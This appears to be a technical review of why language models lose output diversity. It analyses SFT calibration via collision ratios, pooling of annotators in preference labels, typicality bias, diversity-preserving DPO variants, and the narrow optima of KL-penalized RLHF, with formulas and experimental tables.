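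The most direct evidence that training data determine how varied a model's output is comes from a controlled experiment by Springer and colleagues. They drew training sets of about 200,000 stories each from SimpleStories, a collection of two million short stories written by GPT-4o-mini. In one series, the sets covered 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal shares, and in another they covered 8, 12 or 23 types of narrator persona. With ordinary SFT, models trained on more varied sets wrote more varied stories. With anchored training, variety depended much less on the training set, and for personas hardly at all. The amount of data and the model that wrote the training stories stayed the same, so the difference between the SFT models is hard to attribute to anything but the range of topics or personas.

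### The collision ratio

Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with the people it should imitate, using the collision probability. If p is the distribution of people's answers to a prompt and q is the model's, the collision ratio is

R = C(q) / C(p), where C(q) = Σ q_a² and C(p) = Σ p_a²

(This R is unrelated to the R in the previous formula.) A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as people do. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than people's, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion.

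To see where a ratio above or below 1 comes from, imagine fine-tuning the same model many times, each time on a new random sample of people's answers. The probability q_a of answer a varies from run to run. For any varying quantity, the average of the square equals the square of the average plus the variance. If the average of q_a is p_a + b_a, where b_a is the bias, then

average C(q) = Σ (p_a + b_a)² + Σ Var(q_a)

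Expanding the square and dividing by C(p) gives

average R = 1 + [Σ Var(q_a) + Σ b_a² + 2 Σ p_a b_a] / C(p)

The variance and the squared bias can only raise the ratio. The last term, which measures how the bias aligns with people's answers, is positive if the model gives too much probability to common answers and negative if it gives too much to rare ones.

The table applies this to a prompt that people answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, which gives C(p) = 0.52.

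| Model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average collision | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats one randomly chosen person's answer | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.92 |
| Matches the split among ten random people | 0.048 | 0 | 0 | 0.568 | 1.09 |
| 50/50 in every run | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 95/5 in every run | 0 | 0.245 | 0.14 | 0.905 | 1.74 |
| 40/60 in every run | 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.52 | 1 |

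The first row shows the model that memorizes one reference per prompt. Each run produces a model that gives only one answer, but averaged over many runs that answer is A 60% of the time, so there is no bias. Training on ten answers per prompt removes nine-tenths of the variance between runs. The last row shows a limitation of the measure, since a model can have exactly the right amount of variety and still prefer the wrong answer.

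Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the two collision probabilities can differ:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

A match is an event in a pair of answers, so the two collision probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions over pairs, which is the share of probability one would have to move to make them equal. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions over pairs. The two answers in a pair are independent, so this divergence is twice that of a single answer. The collision probabilities therefore differ by at most the square root of the single-answer KL divergence.

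KL(p‖q) is also the part of the loss that training can remove. If it is 0.01 nats, the collision probabilities of p and q differ by at most 0.1. For the 95/5 model it is 0.56 nats, so the bound is 0.75, while the actual difference is 0.385.

Once the excess reaches 1 nat, the bound rules nothing out, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The excess adds up over the tokens of a response, so even 0.02 nats per token reaches 1 nat after fifty tokens. The guarantee is therefore useful for short answers but almost no use for essays or long programs, as Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge.

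### From artificial languages to surveys and programs

Measuring the three terms took many training runs and a known target, so Skobelev and colleagues invented two languages with known next-token probabilities and trained 10,000 very small models on each, 100 at each of 100 dataset sizes. The models trained on the first language started from random weights. Their output was too varied with the smallest datasets and too narrow over most of the range of sizes.

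In the second experiment, the models had first learned to favor 32 common tokens. With 500 training sequences, their collision probability was about 4.5 times that of the language, mostly because of variance. The alignment term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and it never accounted for more than 31% of the excess collision probability. SFT does not inherently narrow or widen a model, but in these experiments training on too little data usually produced too little variety.

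The survey experiment used people's answers to two US surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), and to the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers many countries. Each prompt described a respondent's demographic group, asked a survey question and listed the possible answers. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They compared each model's answer probabilities with the survey answers of groups of at least 60 people.

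A fourth dataset, CodeNet, contains people's solutions to programming problems. Two programs almost never match exactly, so for this dataset the average similarity between programs replaces the collision probability. Similarity is based on how many edits would turn one program's structure into another's. The table gives the median ratio before and after fine-tuning on all the data.

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES | CodeNet |
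|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.64 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 | 0.84 → 1.00 |

On the surveys, three of the four models started with one-third to two-thirds of people's effective number of answers, and after training all four were within 2% of people's number. This comparison included people whose answers were in the training data. When it used only respondents held out of training, the final ratios of model to human were slightly higher, between 1.01 and 1.05.

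Qwen3.5 2B's starting ratio was misleading in the same way as the 40/60 model's, and made fine-tuning look unnecessary. Before fine-tuning, the median total variation distance between a model's answers and people's was at least 0.32 in every case, so matching people's answers would typically have meant moving about a third or more of the model's probability to different answers. After fine-tuning, the medians were between 0.06 and 0.11.

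Fine-tuning on too little data could also do harm. With small samples of GSS answers, the ratio for Qwen3.5 2B rose from 0.99 to as much as 2.22 before coming back down. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model stayed within 10% of the right level on every survey. For the GSS, that is only about eight answers per question, spread over many demographic groups, so the models must have generalized across questions or groups.

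The CodeNet results are weaker evidence. Skobelev and colleagues required the models' programs to be readable as Python but did not check that they solved the problem, so mistakes may account for some of the extra variety in the Qwen programs. Before fine-tuning, only 13.5% of Qwen3.5 4B's outputs were readable, probably because its default settings made it reason at length first. The clearest case is Gemma 3 4B, which started out too narrow and produced readable programs 99% of the time.

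### Whose answers are in the data

In both studies, likelihood training brought the variety of the models' outputs closer to that of their fine-tuning data. Springer's models were broad base models trained on a collection with narrower content. Skobelev's models had already been instruction-tuned, which had left most of them narrow on survey questions, before they were trained on the answers of thousands of people.

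The studies also use different baselines. Suppose a base model has learned people's 60/40 split, and the fine-tuning responses come from a chatbot that answers A 95% of the time. With enough data, SFT produces a 95/5 model. Its collision ratio is 1 relative to the fine-tuning data, which Skobelev and colleagues would call calibrated. The ratio is 1.74 relative to people or the base model, and Springer and colleagues, who compare with the base model, would call that collapse. More responses from the same chatbot would bring the model closer to 95/5. The developers would need responses from people, preferably several for each prompt, to get back to 60/40.

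*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 had lower entropy than the base models and were also worse at predicting the reference texts. We would expect both results if post-training had moved the models toward a different and narrower set of texts. The comparison of Olmo 3 versions by Karouzos and colleagues also suggests that the source of the data matters.

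Neither study settles whether ordinary SFT narrows a model only to the variety of its data or makes it narrower still. Springer and colleagues did not compare the variety of their models' stories with that of the Tulu responses. If SFT neglects rare patterns, as Klypa and Cherednichenko believe, a model would end up narrower than the responses it learned from. The survey models did not end up narrower than their data, but they had up to 4.7 million examples and only had to choose a letter. A typical SFT set has one long response per prompt, which is closer to the conditions under which Qwen3.5 2B got worse.

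It is also unclear how well restored variety carries over to new prompts. Skobelev and colleagues tested the models on the survey questions used in training, whereas chatbot users mostly ask things that are not in the fine-tuning data. The experiments that isolate SFT used models with at most 4 billion parameters, so the decline with size that Springer and colleagues saw in models with up to 72 billion could still be partly due to preference training.

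### Before any fine-tuning

If fine-tuning data can narrow a model, it matters whether the base model was as varied as its training text. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared model output with the available training data for particular tasks. In one example, a model writes only positive reviews of books that readers had mixed opinions about. They also found a benefit, as models more often wrote efficient code. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) made the comparison for base models whose training text is public: OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo.

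They took the first three tokens of 20,000 paragraphs from the training text, had the model continue each one by two tokens, and compared the results with the real continuations. Most openings have only one real continuation in such a sample, so Wu and Farnia could not compute an entropy for each opening separately. They used the identity

H(continuation | opening) = H(opening and continuation) − H(opening)

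with a version of entropy that counts similar texts as partly the same. The scores below are effective numbers of continuations.

| Model | Training text | Model, ordinary sampling | Model, always the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 338.6 | 297.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia 1B | 262.6 | 241.8 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 260.0 | 238.5 | 179.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 265.9 | 239.5 | 174.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 339.2 | 298.4 | 227.4 |

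With ordinary sampling, the models fell 8% to 12% short of their training text, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. A simple word count showed a similar shortfall for OLMo 1B. The real continuations mentioned 95 countries, with an effective number of 54, while the model's mentioned 83, with an effective number of 42. Increasing the temperature to about 1.9 raised the model's entropy to that of the training text, but about 7% of its output then fell outside the text's estimated range.

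A shortfall would mean that training had stopped somewhat short of its goal, but part of the gap may come from the test. The paragraphs came from anywhere in a document, and the model saw each opening without the text before it. Even a model that had learned its data perfectly might continue such fragments with a different amount of variety. The gap was also much smaller with more context. When OLMo 1B was given 32 tokens and wrote 16 more, its variety was only 1.5% below that of the training text.

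Over longer stretches of text, base models can instead become too random. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy of the next word rose as GPT-2 and an older type of network generated more text, whereas a well-calibrated model's entropy would stay level. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* found the same rise in newer models. This is probably because errors accumulate. An odd word makes the text less like the training data, which makes the next prediction less certain.

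Likelihood training on broad data shows no sign of leading to one answer per prompt. Wu and Farnia measured a shortfall of about a tenth, while SFT on Tulu cut the effective number of story labels for Springer's largest model by more than two-thirds. The two measures differ too much to compare exactly, but most of the narrowing evidently happens after pretraining.

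## How preference labels turn several good answers into one winner

Unlike SFT, which trains on a single reference response, preference training could record that two responses to the same prompt are both good. The usual preference label records only which one an annotator preferred, not whether both were good or whether other people would choose differently. Annotators mark one winner and one loser whether they find both responses excellent or both dreadful.

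*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides the building of preference data into three steps. Models write candidate responses, a person or another model judges them, and the developers turn the judgments into training signals, often pairs. The last step can discard information even when the judge gave grades. A plain pair records only which response won, so grades of 9 and 8.9 produce the same label as grades of 9 and 2. Some methods also keep the size of the difference. Others use only pairs with a clear margin, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the near-ties, the best evidence in the data that two answers are about equally good.

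### From labels to a score

To turn labels into a reward, developers commonly fit the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every response a score r:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that A wins depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, A wins half of the comparisons. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, it wins 88%. The loss for one label is −ln P(winner beats loser), so minimizing it is maximum likelihood training on labels instead of tokens.

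Suppose many annotators compare A and B, and 60% prefer A. If P is the predicted chance that A wins, the average loss is −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P). This is the same function as for the 60/40 prompt in SFT, and it is lowest at P = 0.6. The fitted gap is therefore

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

This gap reflects both how much better A is and how many people think so, so very different groups of annotators can produce it. They might all think A is slightly better but judge hastily and pick B 40% of the time. Or 60% might badly want A and 40% badly want B. Or 20% could prefer A while the other 80% don't care and pick at random, which also gives A 60% of the votes. A model that always answers A would suit the first group, but it would fail 40% of the second, and most of the third would have been just as happy with B.

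It is not clear how much of the disagreement between raters is random noise. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give a disagreement rate of 37% for HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, and cite the view that much of it is noise. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most of the disagreements they examined to causes such as underspecified requests and response style. When a request is underspecified, each answer may be right for some users.

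Jiang and colleagues collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, and the annotators often disagreed about which response was better. Ordinary datasets have only about three annotators per item, too few to measure this disagreement. If two responses are equally good, three annotators will all pick the same one a quarter of the time.

### When a tie becomes a win

If annotators split evenly between two answers, the fitted reward gap between them is zero. The reward then favors neither answer, so preference labels alone don't necessarily make a model that produced both stop producing one.

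But real labels usually don't produce an exact tie. Ten annotators who find two answers equally good will split five to five about 25% of the time, and any other split gives a reward gap of at least 0.405, the same gap a true 60% preference would give. A reward model computes its scores from the text, so chance errors on similar pairs partly cancel.

Labeling errors don't cancel out when they all favor the same answer. A judge model that slightly favors A may pick A every time. When all the labels favor A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, just as the SFT loss keeps falling as the label's probability approaches 1. Majority voting has a similar but milder effect. If developers keep only the majority verdict of three annotators, a 60% preference becomes 65% of the labels, and the gap grows from 0.405 to 0.61.

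Slocum and colleagues blame the next step of training, where a small beta can turn even a modest gap into near-certainty. If they are right, small and accidental gaps matter a great deal.

### Pooling annotators who want different things

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what a single score means when annotators judge by different criteria. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. Here, it ranks each response by how often it wins, averaged over all its rivals.

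When the loss is at its minimum, the average win rate that the scores predict for each response equals its actual average win rate. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. A small penalty on large scores changes the numbers but not the order.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

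| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The scores imply that 58% prefer B to A. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have scored 0.405 higher than B. The weaker answers included in the comparison can therefore affect which of two good answers scores higher.

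Pooling annotators' labels is often harmless. If people's judgments differ only by the same kind of random noise on every response, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank responses by their average value to the annotators. Pooling goes wrong when a minority cares much more than the majority. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants that can mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. Suppose 20% of users gain 10 units from the information and the other 80% lose one unit because it annoys them. On average users gain 1.2 units, yet 80% of the labels go against mentioning the grants, so the fitted score for leaving them out is higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. No other way of fitting scores would solve this in general, because a comparison doesn't record how much the annotator cares.

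They also tested pooling on HH-RLHF, where raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one 52% of the time. The figure was 4% with only the harmlessness labels and 25% with both sets, a compromise that raters were never instructed to make.

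A variant that estimates a range of scores for each response could detect the mixture. The text of the responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in its scores on the separate sets, but only 53% on the combined set. The labels still contained evidence of disagreement, which a single score per response would have averaged away.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that a single reward cannot represent divided preferences. The fitted model matches the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. They prove that the pooled reward must differ from the reward that would fit a given group by at least some minimum distance. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the annotators shrinks.

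In an experiment on movie reviews, a majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. The majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so short, positive reviews would have pleased both groups. The experiment therefore doesn't quite match the conflict in the theorem.

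When annotators choose between two answers, the pooled score r preserves the share who prefer each one. A model that gave answers in proportion to exp(r) would split them 60/40, as the annotators did. But the score doesn't record that A and B appeal to different people, and that a user who dislikes A will therefore probably want B.

### A preference for familiar text

Even annotators who agree on their criteria may share a bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favor familiar, predictable text, and that this "typicality bias" is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be truer. Their model of the reward is

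r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x) + noise

where r_true is how useful the response really is, π_ref is a base model's probability for it, and α is the strength of the bias.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters graded each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness grades, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict which response raters found more helpful from the difference in average log-probability per token. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from another large base model, GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

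A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of winning (odds of 1.42 or 1.47 to 1). Zhang and colleagues report an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points, which is the difference between this chance and that of a response one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

Across four other preference datasets and five smaller base models, the preferred response was the one the base model found more probable between 51.6% and 61.7% of the time. These comparisons did not control for correctness. GPT-4 wrote the labels for one of the datasets, so human psychology can't directly explain the result for that dataset.

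The HelpSteer result doesn't isolate familiarity either. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clumsy or badly organized, and a base model will probably give that one a lower probability. Some of α may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for good writing.

This effect may be large enough to explain collapse. Zhang and colleagues show that when answers are equally useful, the best model under this reward raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to sum to one. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, the power is 12.4, which would turn a 60/40 split into 99/1.

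But that calculation mixes two units. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the regression used the average per token. For a response of T tokens, the average is the total divided by T, so the power should be 1 + α/(βT). The table applies this corrected power to the 60/40 prompt and to a request for a joke. For the joke request, the reference model gives one joke 10% of the time and each of ninety others 1% of the time. In both examples, all responses to the prompt have the same length.

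| Response length | Power | Share of A (60% before) | Share of favorite joke (10% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for length | 12.4 | 99% | 100% |
| 5 tokens | 3.3 | 79% | 95% |
| 20 tokens | 1.6 | 65% | 29% |
| 100 tokens | 1.1 | 61% | 13% |

So the measured bias could explain why a model always picks the same name or number, but on a hundred-token story it would have about the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature to 0.9. A smaller beta makes the effect stronger. At a beta of 0.01, the low end of the range that Slocum and colleagues give for practice, the figures for 100 tokens would match the table's figures for 20 tokens.

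These figures could be too low, because most tokens in a story concern wording, and annotators might prefer familiar ideas more strongly than an average over all the tokens would show. The figures could also be too high, since α may include real quality. The bias probably contributes, but the regression doesn't support calling it the main cause in long responses.

Skobelev and colleagues restored variety by adding fine-tuning data. They note that collecting more preference data does not remove typicality bias or the effects of pooling.

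### Good answers outside the pair

Developers who build preference pairs from a model's own samples often score a batch of responses, then label the highest-scoring one the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. They leave out the others, including a runner-up that may be just as good as the winner.

DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the language model. The score of a response is beta times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the reference model. For a pair A against C, the loss depends only on those two responses' scores. It would be equally low if the probability of an unused answer B rose along with A's, but nothing in the data trains the model to raise B's probability.

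Suppose the model gives A and B 40% each and C 20%. If an update raises A's logit by 1 and lowers C's by 1, the probabilities become about 70%, 26% and 5%. B's probability falls by about a third even though B hasn't lost a comparison. On another prompt the best-scoring response may resemble B, so the losses can even out across prompts, unless the scorer consistently gives one kind of answer higher scores.

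Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed the choice of pairs and left the DPO loss alone. Their method, DivPO, works in three steps:

1. Sample a batch of responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put every response near the top of the score range in one group and every response near the bottom in another. With scores from 0 to 10 and a threshold of 10%, the groups are 9 and above, and 1 and below.
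3. Label the rarest response in the top group the winner and the most common one in the bottom group the loser.

At a threshold of 0%, this method selects the best and worst responses, as usual. Rarity can be measured by a response's probability under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by a judge model. Favoring low-probability responses is the opposite of typicality bias.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. Every response in the right format got a reward of 1, so all valid answers were tied. Ordinary DPO trained on pairs of one valid and one invalid response. The online version used new responses sampled from the model throughout training. The table gives results for 10,000 responses, averaged over the three attributes. The last column is the product of the two before it.

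| Training | Valid responses | Distinct values per valid response | Distinct values, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,000 |
| Online DPO | 100.0% | 8.5% | 850 |
| DivPO (by word frequency) | 98.7% | 45.0% | 4,400 |
| Online DivPO (by word frequency) | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

The 45.6% improvement in the paper's abstract is the percentage-point difference between the two online methods. Online DivPO produced more than six times as many distinct values as online DPO. The loss of variety under ordinary DPO is less certain than it appears, because a larger pool of valid responses contains more repeats, which lowers the share of distinct values even if the model hasn't changed. But online DPO clearly did narrow the model, since it gave fewer distinct values in more than twice as many valid responses.

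Those labels were not intended to rank any name above another. The online model's answers still became less varied, so a tie in the reward was not enough to preserve its original variety.

In the second test, the models generated five keywords for a story with a given title. With a threshold of 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more unique words than DPO, but the reward model scored its responses 6.4% lower. When the untrained Llama model wrote full stories from the keywords, the advantage in unique words shrank to 15%. At a threshold of 1%, which admitted only the closest runners-up, the stories were no more varied than with DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues had to accept somewhat lower scores to get more variety.

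### Pairs matched on quality

DivPO's winners are both rarer and better than its losers, so each label combines a preference for rarity with a preference for quality. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, tried to separate the two with a method called REDIPO. For each of about 5,500 prompts, they sampled 16 responses from an instruction-tuned model and 16 from its base model, and had the tuned model rewrite the base responses in its own style. After removing unsafe and poor responses, they paired only those with similar reward scores. The winner in each pair was the response further in meaning from its nearest neighbor in the batch. They then ran ordinary DPO on these pairs.

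The table gives the average number of distinct answers in ten responses on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After DPO | After DivPO | After REDIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

REDIPO recovered more than half of the lost variety in every model, but Llama's accuracy on a test of following exact instructions fell from 74% to 68%. It fell further with DPO and DivPO. The results come from single training runs on fairly small models.

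Surprisingly, DivPO produced no gain here, despite the earlier results. Lanchantin and colleagues tested it on the kinds of request they had trained on and counted distinct words or values, whereas NoveltyBench covers many kinds of request and counts distinct meanings. Samuel and colleagues also used the version of DivPO that treats improbable text as rare, and an improbable response may just be an odd wording of the usual answer.

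Olmo was also retrained with parts of REDIPO removed. When the pairs were chosen at random from the same filtered responses, the score was 5.76, almost the same as before training. Good responses from the base model therefore did not restore variety unless the labels favored the unusual ones. Removing the rule that paired responses must have similar rewards lowered the score only to 7.18, so matching on quality mainly protected other abilities.

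These experiments show that preference labels can increase the variety of a model's answers. They are weaker evidence that ordinary labels reduce it. Ordinary DPO, with pairs chosen for a large difference in reward, clearly reduced variety only in Llama. When asked to name a style of combat sport, Llama trained this way replied "One style of combat sports is Boxing" all ten times. The training prompts came from a different collection, so the preference labels probably included no comparison of boxing with judo.

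## Why the best policy under a reward is often a narrow one

How much a small gap in reward, like the 0.405 between A and B when 60% of annotators prefer A, narrows a model depends on the objective that developers then train the model to maximize. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the policy. For the usual objective, they can write down the best policy exactly, and it is often much narrower than the preferences behind the reward.

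### Reward alone

The simplest objective is the expected reward, the average score of the model's responses. If A scores 0.405, B scores 0 and the model answers A with probability q, the expected reward is 0.405q, which is highest at q = 1. The best policy would still always answer A however small the gap between the two scores. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two responses that annotators prefer 51% to 49%. The first gets a slightly higher reward, so the best policy never gives the second.

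Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that better training would not prevent it, because the best policy would give only the top-scoring response even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search covered every possible response. Cross-entropy loss grows without limit as B's probability approaches zero, but expected reward has no comparable penalty for dropping B.

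When several responses tie for the top score, every split of probability between them has the same expected reward. If A and B both score 1, then 60/40, 50/50 and 100/0 splits all have an expected reward of 1. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this is the normal situation in RLVR, where every correct response scores 1. Under such an objective, the policy can collapse onto one response but doesn't have to. The Olmo 3 developers, who dropped the KL penalty, used this kind of objective.

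### The optimum with a KL penalty

With the penalty, the objective for one prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Both sums average over the model's own responses, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

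The objective then becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Training can't change Z, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In their view, this is why the penalty preserves the reference model's fluency and variety.

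DPO has the same optimum. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in any comparison of two responses. DPO uses the remainder as the score it fits to the labels, so its loss is lowest when the policy splits probability between A and B as π* does.

### When rewards differ

Z also cancels in the ratio of two responses:

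π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose the reference model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, and A's reward is 0.405 higher. At a beta of 1, the ratio of A to B under the best policy is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A gets 69%. At a beta of 0.1, the exponential of the reward gap divided by beta is 57.7, so the ratio is 1.5 × 57.7 = 86.5 and A gets 98.9%. The table gives A's share under the best policy for three sets of labels, all with the same 60/40 reference model.

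| Beta | Equal rewards | 51% of annotators prefer A | 60% of annotators prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 61% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 69% | 98.9% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 77% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 98.8% | over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of people's preferences. When a share p of annotators prefer a response y, the best policy gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β). Typical values of β, between 0.01 and 0.1, raise p to a power between 10 and 100.

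GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that collapse can be the optimal solution to the objective. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and beta is 0.001, which they describe as common, the optimal policy makes the response with 0.1 more reward about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. More computing power and better optimization would only bring a model closer to this optimum.

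Beta also determines which answer is more likely when the reward and the reference model rank the answers differently. Suppose the reference model still gives A 60% and B 40%, but 60% of annotators prefer B. The best policy gives A the higher probability if beta is above 1, splits evenly at 1, and gives B 97.5% at 0.1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to conclude the opposite, that the penalty rules out collapse. An exponential is never zero, so π* gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference model could produce.

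But a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. In the bottom right cell of the table, B has a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. If a billion people each drew a billion responses, B would come up once or twice in total. Language models also compute token probabilities with exponentials, so even the model that janus found repeating a stock reply gave every alternative a nonzero probability.

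The formula does give a weaker guarantee. If a response scores R below the best one, its probability falls by at most a factor of exp(R/β). That factor is only about 2.7 when β equals R, but nearly 500 million when R is 1 and β is 0.05. The penalty prevents collapse if β is large compared with the differences in reward, but at typical settings β is often too small.

### Keeping the annotators' split

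Even at a beta of 1, the best policy gives A 69% of the probability, although the annotators and the reference model both favored it only 60/40, because the formula multiplies the two preferences together. Xiao and colleagues regard this as a bias in the method itself, since it remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's answer almost disappears, preference collapse. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another member of the f-divergences, a broad family of measures that includes both orders of KL, does not remove the bias.

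Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus equal to the entropy of the model's responses. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the annotators' 60/40 split regardless of the reference model's probabilities. They call this preference matching. But the reference model also helps keep responses fluent, so for language they had to restrict the method to responses that resemble natural text.

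In tests, preference matching lowered the KL divergence between the trained model and the preferences implied by the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. Both models still fell well short of matching those preferences.

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate the penalty into two parts:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

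The first part, entropy, rewards variety. The second is the cross-entropy −Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y), which penalizes responses that are improbable under the reference model. Because both parts share one beta, developers who loosen the tie to the reference model also reduce the reward for variety. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy a weight of its own, w, and the best policy becomes proportional to

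π_ref(y)^(β/w) × exp(r(y)/w)

For the 60/40 prompt with a gap of 0.405 and a beta of 0.1, A gets 98.9% of the probability when w equals beta, as in ordinary RLHF or DPO. It gets 90% when w is 0.2 and 61% when w is 1.

Raising w resembles raising the sampling temperature, except that it flattens the probabilities of whole responses instead of individual tokens. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and compared the two approaches using three measures of quality and three of variety. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations, and in six of them it also beat sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens.

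In a separate experiment on grade-school mathematics, models had 128 attempts at each problem. On the hardest problems, Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, as expected if variety helps mainly when a model's most likely approach fails.

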